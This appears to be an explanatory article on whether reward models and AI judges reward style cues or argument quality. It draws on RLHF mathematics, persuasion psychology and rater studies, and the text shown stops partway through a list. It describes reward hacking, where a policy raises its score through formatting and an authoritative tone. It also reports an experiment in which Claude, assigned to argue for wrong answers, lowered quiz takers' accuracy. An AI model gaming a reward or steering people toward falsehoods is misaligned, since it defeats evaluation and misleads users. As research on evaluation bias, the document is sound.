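# Do reward models and AI judges respond to style or to argument?

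## Reward models, AI judges and the difference between a cue and an argument

Reward models and AI judges grade language models' answers in place of a person. Developers use the grades to train new models and to rank finished ones. A reward model is a neural network that takes in an answer and returns a single number. Its builders train it on a record of which answers people, or other AI systems, preferred. An AI judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade or compare answers. The term *preference judge* covers both. A high grade from either is hard to interpret because it may reflect what an answer says, how it looks, or both.

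Suppose a user asks how to store hard-boiled eggs. One model answers in plain prose:

Hard-boiled eggs keep for about a week in the refrigerator. They should be chilled within two hours of cooking and kept in their shells until you eat them.

Another answers with a heading and bullet points:

> **Storing hard-boiled eggs**
> - Keep for about a week in the refrigerator
> - Chill within two hours of cooking
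> - Leave the shells on until you eat them

The two answers give the same facts, so if one is right the other is too. A judge comparing them should probably call a tie, although the list in the second answer may make it easier to use and therefore slightly better for the person who asked.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built fifty pairs of this kind, each with the same content in plain prose and in markdown (the notation that chat programs turn into headings, bullets and bold type), and set the correct verdict at "tie". To check whether the layout helps readers, Soumik and a volunteer each picked the version they would rather read and use from thirty of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time. They agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, which is about the rate expected by chance.

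If the sixty verdicts are independent, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 69%, a range that includes no preference (50%). But the 57% figure is still useful for showing what happens to a faint preference once a reward model has learned it.

### How comparisons become a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) breaks it into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The language model being trained in this last step is called the *policy*.

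For the comparisons, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a finer scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the result to a chosen answer and a rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. The record also leaves out the rater's reason. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that this reason is generally unknown, perhaps even to the rater.

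To turn these votes into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

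The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the reward r. For each pair of answers in the data, the training program computes the loss −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the formula does not imply that human values really are a single number. They are much messier, and the formula is a local approximation.

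Now let many raters compare pairs like the egg answers, and let 57% of them choose the list. If *d* is the reward gap in favour of the list, the average loss is

−0.57 ln sigmoid(d) − 0.43 ln sigmoid(−d)

and it is lowest where sigmoid(d) = 0.57. Solving for *d* gives ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. A reward model that fits these votes well therefore scores the list 0.28 higher than the prose, though the two hold the same facts.

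The figure would be 57% if every rater were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards lists, or if 57% of raters strongly preferred lists and 43% strongly disliked them. It would also be the same whether the lists helped anyone or only looked more professional.

What a reward model learns also depends on which answers the developers choose to compare. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format and refusals but not subtler ones about truthfulness.

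### How an AI judge differs

An AI judge takes its standard of quality from its earlier training and the instructions in its prompt, so it needs no votes of its own. Lambert reprints the prompt of MT-Bench, an early and much-copied chat evaluation. The prompt tells the judge to be impartial, to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, to write a short explanation, and then to output a code for A, B or a tie. It also tells the judge not to let the length of the answers influence it. These last two criteria, detail and length, partly conflict, because a more detailed answer is nearly always longer. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence against length bias to their own judge prompt, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

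Judges differ in the form of their output. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on a scale, yes-or-no verdicts, choices between two answers, and selections from several options. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) groups the methods by whether the judge sees one answer, two or a whole list at once. The form of output can prevent a judge from giving the correct verdict. Hou and colleagues instructed their judges to reply with only "A" or "B", which is a reasonable way to get clean data but rules out a tie, the correct verdict on the egg answers. A reward model has much the same problem, because it will almost never give two answers exactly the same score.

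Some AI judges, called reasoning judges, write out a chain of thought before they give a score. In principle, this gives them room to check the content of an answer. A standard reward model goes straight from the text to a number.

AI judges have spread largely because they are cheap. Lambert says that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one AI verdict costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has the reverse. If human raters have different tastes in formatting, their preferences partly cancel out, but a single AI judge biased toward lists applies that bias to every pair.

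### What the scores do next

In the last step of RLHF the policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked this can drag the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give, the policy maximises

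average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving.

The formula has an exact solution. At the optimum, the odds of the policy writing a list rather than prose equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(0.28/β). If a model begins by writing lists half the time, it ends up writing them 57% of the time with β at 1, which matches the raters' split, and 94% of the time with β at 0.1. These percentages are only illustrative, because real training runs stop short of the optimum and real rewards mix many features together. Still, a small majority among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in the policy, even though no rater asked for one.

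*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues list formatting and an authoritative tone among the easy features that a policy can exploit in this way.

In the same loop, developers can use AI judges to label the pairs used to train a reward model, or to score the policy's answers directly, often against a written checklist for each prompt.

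Ranking models uses the same mathematics, except that the hidden reward belongs to a whole model instead of a single answer, and the votes come from many different prompts. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 13 models with web search from about 12,000 user votes, using Bradley-Terry scores alongside plain win rates. When an AI judge replaces the users, its verdicts supply the wins and losses. Either way, if one model formats its answers and its rival does not, the preference for formatting affects the ranking along with every other preference.

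### Cues and arguments

An *argument* here is a reason in the answer that bears on whether its conclusion is right. Argument quality is how well these reasons support the conclusion. A *cue* is a feature that can sway a verdict without bearing on whether the answer is right, such as a confident tone or the heading above the egg instructions. Psychologists who study persuasion say that people take the central route when they weigh a message's arguments, and the peripheral route when they rely on cues such as length or an expert's name. Their experiments identify conditions that make people switch routes.

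The definitions are clear enough, but actual features are hard to sort with them. Length is the plainest example. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average, but 14 words are enough for one more fact from the article. The 74% is an association, and judges that rewarded completeness could produce the same figure.

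Soumik separates the two readings with two sets of answer pairs. In the first, a language model padded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. In the second, Soumik cut thorough answers from about 485 words to about 182. Answers of roughly 180 words are therefore padded in the first set and incomplete in the second. A judge that picks the longer answer is wrong in the first set, where it shows *verbosity bias*, and right in the second.

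Citations are a harder case because their value depends on a page outside the answer. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 in their model of the votes, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. By the Bradley-Terry formula, one more unit of either on the study's normalised scale gives an answer about 57% of the vote against an otherwise equal one. If users had treated citations purely as evidence, the irrelevant ones should have had a coefficient near zero. Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to users for other reasons.

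In *SciArena* (2025), by contrast, researchers voting on answers about scientific literature clearly favoured citations that were relevant and correctly placed. They seem to have treated citations as evidence, while the readers in the other study seem to have treated them as decoration.

What the judge can check also matters. Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and gave the same pairs to four AI judges, which, unlike the human voters, could not open the cited papers. With length and unique content held constant, a one-standard-deviation advantage in the diversity of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points among the humans and by 5.2 to 7.5 points among the AI judges. An AI judge without access to the papers can assess little beyond whether a citation looks plausible, so the citation works mostly as a cue, even where it would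 be good evidence for somebody who followed it up.

Whether a judge should mark down a hedge also depends on the state of the evidence. "This probably works" is a weak answer if the matter is settled and an accurate one if it is not. The judge can't simply trust the wording, because *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that language models' expressions of confidence and doubt are an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Genuine uncertainty and performed hesitancy can also be expressed in exactly the same words. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes the two and notes that earlier computational work on hedging had not.

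A preference for some feature therefore does not by itself show a fault in the judge. In ordinary data, the features also appear together. Lambert prints two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single plain sentence, and the other is a page of headings and bullets that includes advice the first lacks, on morning light and on what to do when lying awake. A rater who picks the second may be responding to the bullets or to the advice, and the vote doesn't show which. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed, or the reverse. Even then, a human baseline like the 57% is useful, since some layouts do help readers.

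Three questions about preference judges remain. When cues and arguments favour different answers, which determines the judge's verdict? Do the conditions that change human judgement, such as more thought, more knowledge or a distraction, also change a learned judge's verdicts? And when developers train a policy on the judge's scores, does the policy learn to give better answers, or answers with more of whatever the judge happened to reward?

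## The 1981 exam experiment and the two routes to persuasion

Psychologists were trying to separate the effects of cues and arguments long before anyone trained a reward model. A listener who agrees with an expert may accept the expert's arguments or simply defer to the expert's credentials, and the agreement alone doesn't show which. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the arguments and the credentials independently, along with how much the listeners had at stake.

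Their 145 participants were undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The researchers told them that the new chancellor wanted ideas for policy changes, that several groups had recorded statements that might air on campus radio, and that the psychology department was helping to rate the broadcast quality. Each student then heard one recording over headphones. The same man spoke in every recording, and he argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate.

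The researchers varied three things and used all eight combinations:

- The changes would take effect either the following year, when the students might have to sit the exam themselves, or in ten years.
- The report behind the speech came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, with a Princeton professor in the chair, or from a class at a local high school.
- The speech contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones, at equal length. One strong argument was that falling scores on standardised tests had turned around at universities that brought in the exam. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

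A pretest had supplied the arguments. Strong ones had drawn mostly favourable thoughts from other students, and weak ones mostly objections.

Afterwards the students rated the exam on several scales, and the researchers converted the ratings into one standardised score. A score of zero is about average, and higher scores are more favourable.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
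| Exam next year, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Exam in ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who might face the exam, support for it averaged about 1.1 higher after strong arguments than after weak ones, but only 0.1 higher when the source was the commission rather than the high school class. When the exam was ten years away, the difference between strong and weak arguments was only about 0.3, while the difference between the sources was 0.7. A separate group of 18 students, who heard no speech, averaged −0.18. Only the students who heard strong arguments for an exam due next year were reliably more favourable than this group, with either source.

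### Why the interaction is the evidence

Averaged over all students, strong arguments raised agreement (F = 20.35), and so did the expert source (F = 16.24). F compares the variation that a factor accounts for with the background variation between people, and in a sample of this size it has to reach about 3.91 to pass the usual 5% threshold. These averaged effects, called main effects, are large here, but they provide little evidence for two routes, because they would also appear if every student gave some weight to the arguments and some to the source, in the same proportions whatever the stakes.

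Suppose a student's attitude is

attitude = a × argument quality + s × source expertise

The main effects show that *a* and *s* are above zero on average. The two-route claim is that *a* rises and *s* falls as the issue matters more. Testing this claim requires looking for interactions, which here means checking whether the effects of the arguments and the source each differ between the two levels of involvement. The interaction between involvement and argument quality gave F = 6.05, and the one between involvement and expertise gave F = 3.92, just above the threshold for significance.

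Among involved students, one effect grew while the other nearly vanished. Freer use of the ends of the rating scale doesn't explain this, because it should have increased both effects. Nor does distrust of the whole broadcast, which should have reduced both.

The strong and weak speeches each had eight arguments and were the same length, so students had to pay some attention to what the speaker said to tell them apart. Memory does not seem to explain the result, since involved students recalled no more arguments than the others, and the number a student recalled barely correlated with agreement.

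Students rated how qualified their source was on an 11-point scale, giving the expert source 6.8 and the high school class 5.7. Those who heard strong arguments rated their source 7.6, while those who heard weak ones rated it 4.9. The students evidently inferred expertise more from the arguments than from the label the researchers had supplied, so the label was a fairly weak cue. Its weakness can't explain the interaction, since the same label had a large effect on the uninvolved students, but it does make the near-zero source effect among the involved students less impressive.

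### Counting arguments and weighing them

Chaiken (1980) had reported a similar pattern a year earlier in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*. Students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as switching to a three-term year. Some students expected a later interview and discussion on the same topic, while the others expected to discuss a different one.

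Among the involved students, six arguments changed opinions by about 1.7 points more on a 15-point scale than two arguments did, and the administrator's likability made no reliable difference. Among the uninvolved students, the likable administrator changed opinions by about 1.4 points more than the unlikable one did, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference.

This looks like the exam result, but neither interaction was significant (p = .25 and .24). The effects that were not reliable still ran in the same direction, at 0.6 and 0.8 points. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. Chaiken acknowledged the weakness and ran a second experiment with 80 students that compared five arguments from an unlikable speaker with one from a likable speaker. This time the interaction was significant (F = 4.30). Uninvolved students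 clearly preferred the likable speaker's single argument, while involved students leaned slightly and unreliably the other way.

Petty and colleagues raised a different objection, that the number of arguments can itself work as a cue. Readers can see that a message has six arguments without thinking about any of them, and may conclude that a position with so much support is probably right. Chaiken's involved readers might therefore have responded to the number of arguments, while the uninvolved readers responded to the likable speaker. For this reason, the exam experiment used eight arguments in every message. The length of an AI system's answer raises the same difficulty, because it can also work as a cue.

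Petty and Cacioppo tested this directly in 1984 with an experiment that independently varied the number of arguments and their strength. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies, highlight that nine weak arguments persuaded uninvolved people much more than involved ones. They suggest that uninvolved people took the number of arguments as a point in the proposal's favour, while involved people considered the arguments and found them weak.

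In the best-known follow-up, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann gave 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, one of them for an invented product, Edge disposable razors. Involved readers expected to choose a brand of razor as a gift and learned that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. Uninvolved readers expected to choose a toothpaste and learned that Edge was on trial only on the East Coast. The Edge advertisement had a strong version, which promised twice as many close shaves as the nearest competitor, and a weak version, which promised a razor that "can only be used once but will be memorable". Either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens of Bakersfield, California, endorsed the razor.

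On a scale from −4 to +4, strong arguments raised the razor's rating by 3.1 points among involved readers and by 0.9 among uninvolved ones. Celebrity endorsers raised it by 1.1 points among uninvolved readers and lowered it by 0.2 among involved ones, though the drop was not statistically reliable. Involvement interacted significantly with both arguments (F = 18.47) and endorsers (F = 5.94), and both interactions were larger than in the exam experiment. The arguments' effect on uninvolved readers was smaller but still statistically reliable, so the two routes seem to differ in degree.

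### What makes people think about a message

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out the theory behind these experiments. *Elaboration* is how much a person thinks about the arguments about an issue, including how they fit with what the person already knows. It ranges from no thought at all to careful examination of every point. People generally want correct opinions, but they can't examine everything they hear. The central route therefore requires both motivation and ability. When either is low, cues have more influence.

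The theory also predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer and guide behaviour better. Chaiken's data give some support to the first prediction. An experimenter telephoned her students about ten days later, under the pretext of a campus survey. Opinion change had fallen from 2.59 to 1.65 among uninvolved students who had read the likable administrator's message, but had held roughly steady among involved students.

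Chaiken's theory, the *heuristic-systematic model*, explains persuasion in much the same way. Systematic processing corresponds to the central route, while heuristic processing means applying simple rules learned from experience, such as "people generally agree with people they like". According to Simply Psychology's article *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the main difference is that Chaiken's two modes can operate at the same time, and people stop thinking once they feel confident enough. Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to lose influence as elaboration rises. Both theories predict the exam result, so the result can't show which is right.

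Of the three conditions that affect motivation, personal relevance is the best tested. The exam experiment varied it by changing the proposed exam's starting date. In an earlier version, described by Johnson and Eagly, Petty and Cacioppo set the exam at either the students' own university or a distant one. Relevance made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less so.

Another is accountability, the expectation of having to explain one's view to others. Chaiken's involved students come close to this condition because they expected an interview. They spent longer reading and recalled more arguments. But when Johnson and Eagly pooled five experiments of this type, including Chaiken's, they found that expecting an audience made people slightly less open to persuasion, and by the same amount for strong and weak arguments. So reading more carefully does not necessarily make people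 better at judging arguments by their strength. Johnson and Eagly suspect that people who expect questions move to a safe middle position.

The last is *need for cognition*, a lasting tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, Cacioppo and Petty measured it by writing 45 questionnaire items and keeping the 34 that separated university faculty from assembly-line workers. In a 1983 experiment with Morris, they found that argument quality mattered more to people who scored high on the trait. Researchers later disputed whether that finding replicates.

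Distraction reduces a listener's ability to think about a message. Simply Psychology reports that Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) found that distraction made strong messages less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. Listeners normally respond to a strong message with favourable thoughts and to a weak one with silent objections, and distracted listeners have fewer of both. *The danger of not being typical* (2025) did not find the same pattern in an experiment where some participants judged a bank's web page while performing a working-memory task. Strong messages did better than weak ones, but the task did not reliably change the gap between them.

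Knowledge should help people judge whether an argument holds, but it also gives them grounds to disregard it. In a 1988 experiment by Liberman, the message was about essay exams, which the students knew first-hand. Involvement made strong arguments less persuasive, the opposite of what was predicted. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the students' personal experience outweighed arguments they admitted were strong.

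The effect of thinking time is harder to isolate. Miller and colleagues (1976), whose experiment Chaiken discusses, found that a faster speaker was more persuasive. This could have been because listeners had less time to think about each point, but the researchers found no sign that speed had hurt comprehension or interrupted objections. Listeners found the fast speaker more credible, so speed itself was a cue.

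### One feature in several roles

Before the razor experiment, Petty and Cacioppo had tried a shampoo advertisement and varied the endorsers' looks. Looks mattered equally to involved and uninvolved readers, though they had expected them to matter only to the uninvolved. They suggested that the endorsers' hair may have served as visible evidence that the shampoo worked. If so, the same photograph could be an argument to readers who were thinking carefully as well as a cue to those who weren't.

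This is a general principle of the theory. A variable can serve as an argument or a cue, or it can change how much and in what direction a person thinks. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows riders in the mountains and, below them, a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker worried about health may read the reasons as arguments, while a teenage non-smoker may notice only that there are twenty. The scenery may briefly make an older non-smoker feel good about the brand, but it may be highly relevant to a teenage smoker who chooses a brand for its image.

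Rhetorical questions are an example of the third role. Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker (1981) found that they made uninvolved listeners think more about a message, probably because those listeners had been thinking so little, but disrupted the thinking of involved listeners.

In this theory, whether something counts as an argument depends on what the person considers central to the matter. Snyder and DeBono (1985) showed people coffee advertisements that promised either a cosy evening or a blend of three flavours. People who cared a good deal about how they came across were willing to pay more after seeing the cosy evening advertisements, while others were willing to pay more after seeing the flavour ones. Petty and Cacioppo place both groups on the central route. Their definition of an argument is looser than one that includes only features that bear on whether an answer is correct. Under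 that stricter definition, a confident tone is a cue, even though a reader may sincerely take it as evidence.

This flexibility is a weakness because a researcher who gets an unexpected result can assign the variable a new role afterward, as Petty and Cacioppo did with the hair explanation. The principle is testable when researchers fix the role before they collect the data, as they then did for the razor. They chose a cue that most people in a pretest considered irrelevant to the product's merits, stated in advance what effect it should have, and got the predicted result.

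### What makes an argument strong

The pretest raises a more basic problem, because Petty and Cacioppo define a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it. It is then unsurprising that people who think about strong messages find them persuasive. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), compared this to the finding that bachelors are unmarried. If the prediction failed, a researcher could always conclude that the arguments had not been strong or that the participants had not been thinking.

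The objection is right about part of the evidence. But the definition does not guarantee that moving an exam from ten years away to next year will make students think about it, or that the source will lose influence when they do. Those are empirical claims that the exam experiment could have contradicted. The definition also leaves open whether thinking brings people closer to the better argument or only to the one that other students liked.

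In the 2002 study, two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, answered a set of critical questions about each of eighteen of Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments. For an argument that explains rising grades by harder work, for instance, they asked whether other explanations were plausible. The strong arguments earned favourable answers 90% of the time and unfavourable ones 3% of the time, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak arguments. So the arguments that students liked were also better by a standard that did not depend on students' opinions.

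It is less clear that the students were responding to the reasoning. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) distinguishes argument strength, how likely the exam is to have the promised result, from argument valence, how desirable that result is. Higher starting salaries are desirable and greater student anxiety is not, and a student can notice this without examining any evidence. When Areni and Lutz had participants rate the original arguments, the strong and weak sets differed only in valence. The 2002 judges found differences in both, which suggests that the reasoning did have weaknesses and that ordinary readers missed them. The involved students of 1981 were certainly attending to content, but they may have attended more to whether they would like the predicted results than to whether the evidence supported the predictions.

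### One process or two

In 1999 Kruglanski and Thompson proposed that there is only one route. Their *unimodel* treats all persuasion as if-then reasoning from evidence. A listener may reason that if an expert recommends the exam, it is probably a good idea, or that if the exam raises test scores, it is probably a good idea. The two inferences have the same form but differ in how hard the evidence is to process.

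Kruglanski and Thompson pointed out that the classic experiments had made the arguments long and complex and the cues short and simple. The exam experiment did this too, pairing eight developed arguments with a brief note about the source. Uninvolved students may have followed the source because that evidence was easier to process. Simply Psychology reports that when the information about an expert was a résumé of several pages, it swayed only the people who were thinking hard. They also argued that when cues and arguments are equally relevant, the difference between the routes tends to disappear.

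Defenders of the two-route theory reply that a long résumé, read carefully, functions as an argument. That reply is consistent with the theory, but it makes the two accounts so similar that it is hard to see what experiment would distinguish them. The 1981 interactions show that involvement changes what persuades people, but they don't distinguish the accounts, because a single process that takes in harder evidence as effort rises could produce the same results. Anyone comparing the influence of a cue with that of an argument should first match the two for length and difficulty.

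### Pooled results and replications

Johnson and Eagly found that experiments had used "involvement" to mean three different things. In some, the issue touched people's lasting values, and involvement made them harder to persuade even with strong arguments. In others, people expected an audience. In the third kind, the issue affected outcomes such as a degree or a purchase. Only this kind of involvement made strong arguments more persuasive (by 0.31 standard deviations) and weak ones less persuasive (by 0.26).

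The results behind those averages differed greatly between research groups. Johnson and Eagly noticed that the predicted pattern came mainly from Petty, Cacioppo and their associates, whom they called the Ohio State researchers because several had trained at that university. In that group's experiments, involvement raised the persuasiveness of strong arguments by 0.56 and lowered that of weak ones by 0.58. In other researchers' experiments, the figures were 0.14 and 0.01, neither reliably different from zero.

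Johnson and Eagly caution that they were not testing the elaboration likelihood model. They compared high with low involvement at each level of argument strength, whereas Petty and Cacioppo care more about strong against weak arguments at each level of involvement. The caution is fair for the separate comparisons, but the interaction is the same either way:

(strong, high − strong, low) − (weak, high − weak, low) = (strong, high − weak, high) − (strong, low − weak, low)

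By this arithmetic, the interaction is about 1.14 in the Ohio State experiments and 0.13 in the rest. These figures are rough because the strong and weak averages come from partly different sets of experiments, and because Johnson and Eagly chose this grouping after seeing the results. Differences in the arguments did not explain the gap. The Ohio State group may have created involvement more effectively or left weaker results unpublished, but Johnson and Eagly could not tell which. Eleven of the twenty experiments on outcomes used the same topic, the comprehensive exam.

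Later evidence is mostly more favourable. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the central prediction, according to Simply Psychology. A recent experiment with 395 students, which used the model's methods to study emotional appeals, found that high involvement made arguments seem stronger and that appeals to positive emotions scored higher than neutral or negative ones. But the rise in perceived strength was general, whereas the theory predicts that high involvement widens the gap between good and bad arguments, with the bad ones seeming weaker.

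The most thorough replication work concerns the 1983 finding that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking (those high in "need for cognition"). Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated well-known experiments at many sites, failed to reproduce it. Petty and Cacioppo replied that the project's procedure had limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then compared a revised procedure with the Many Labs one and found the effect only with the revised procedure.

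The Many Labs side then ran the comparison again in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017), with 1,219 people in nine locations. With the revised procedure, need for cognition and argument quality did interact (p < .001), so the original finding seems to be real. The interaction was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated, and the revised procedure did not reliably outperform the old one (p = .135). Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples.

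The reported f² of 0.025 means that the interaction accounts for variation equal to 2.5% of what the statistical model leaves unexplained. An experiment needs roughly 315 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that small. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance* (2022), an eye-tracking trial of messages about exercise, found no sign that need for cognition changed how people responded to the two kinds of message. With 50 participants, it would probably have missed an effect of this size.

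## When human raters check the content of an AI answer

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone or complex wording sways the people whose votes train reward models. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also annotated 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

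The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, especially when an answer sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. Complex wording did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. All these findings depend on the researchers' own annotations, which the researchers admit are not strictly unbiased.

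In a separate test on 900 answers, one group of raters scored overall quality and another marked errors. Refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, probably because a refusal is easy to see while checking a fact takes work. Unrelated flaws also affected how raters judged facts. When shown an answer to a different prompt, raters marked it as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of what the user had asked.

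The models in this study are long obsolete, but people who rate answers still face much the same task.

### Confident wording in conversation

Confidence also stands out in an experiment where an AI system argued with people directly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Others earned money for persuading quiz takers, over live chat, to choose particular answers. For some quiz takers, the persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had to argue for the wrong answer on about half of the questions, chosen at random.

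Quiz takers picked the answer Claude argued for in 68% of cases and the answer human persuaders argued for in 60%. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for correct answers and fell to 55% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, to 78% and 62%.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, against 14 for the humans, and its text required about eight years of schooling to read, against three and a half. Length and complexity could therefore explain its advantage. Liu and colleagues tested length with a mediation analysis, which multiplies how much more of a feature Claude used by how strongly that feature predicted compliance. Analyzed alone, length seemed to account for 6.5 points of an advantage of roughly eight. When the analysis also included tone and emotional content, length's share fell to 4.8 points and was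 no longer statistically significant. Only words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", kept a reliable share, of about 1.4 points.

Length may still have mattered. Its estimated share is over three times that of the certainty words, but the plausible range runs from −1.4 to 10.9 points. Claude wrote so much more than the humans that it is hard to separate length from everything else that differed between them. Liu and colleagues also measured complexity, which they suggest may signal expertise, but they did not include it in the mediation analysis, all of which was exploratory.

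Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by roughly one point per question. After a quiz taker stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Quiz takers who resisted a human persuader in the same way showed no such drop. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3 showed no reliable overall advantage over the human persuaders, although it was better at misleading people.

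*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including an earlier version of the Claude experiment. On average, language models and people were almost equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations), but the results varied widely from study to study. Claude's advantage is therefore a finding about one model in one kind of quiz. The pooled studies end in May 2025, and later models may well do better.

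### Motivation: pay and time

In the classic persuasion experiments, people weighed arguments when they had both the motivation and the ability. Unlike the 1981 exam experiment, the rater studies below don't vary cues, content and conditions independently. They measure accuracy, which is weaker evidence that raters weighed the arguments, because a rater can also become more accurate by deferring to an AI system that is usually right. The most informative cases are therefore those where the AI system is wrong.

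Pay is the most obvious way to motivate a rater. Hosking and colleagues suggest that using trained raters with incentives could partly reduce the biases they found, but they did not test this. The quiz takers who interacted with Claude had money at stake, and it still led them to wrong answers. There was no unpaid group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without the money.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, varied what people knew about their pay. After chatting with GPT-3.5, each of the 192 participants answered four hard questions, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus on top of about £18. Knowing this had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they moved toward the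 model's answer.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of pay in general, because the bonus did not reward correct answers. To earn it, participants had to question the model so well that imitating their strategy made the model at least ten percentage points more accurate, and nobody managed this. A bonus for each correct answer might work better.

Participants spent about seven minutes on each question, but the researchers did not randomly assign different amounts of time, so the benefit of more time is also an assumption. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had people put in extra effort by researching GPT-4's answers online, and they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

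### Ability: evidence, practice and expertise

The evidence on ability is better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked raters whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They gave nine groups of raters different forms of this output and left a tenth group unassisted. They compared the groups on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. On these sentences, the fact-checker was right about 60% of the time and unassisted raters were right 69% of the time.

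Raters who saw only the search results and quotations reached 73%, a small but statistically significant improvement. None of the other forms of help reliably raised accuracy. The reason becomes clear when the sentences are split by whether the fact-checker got them right:

- Where it was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79%. Adding its reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%.
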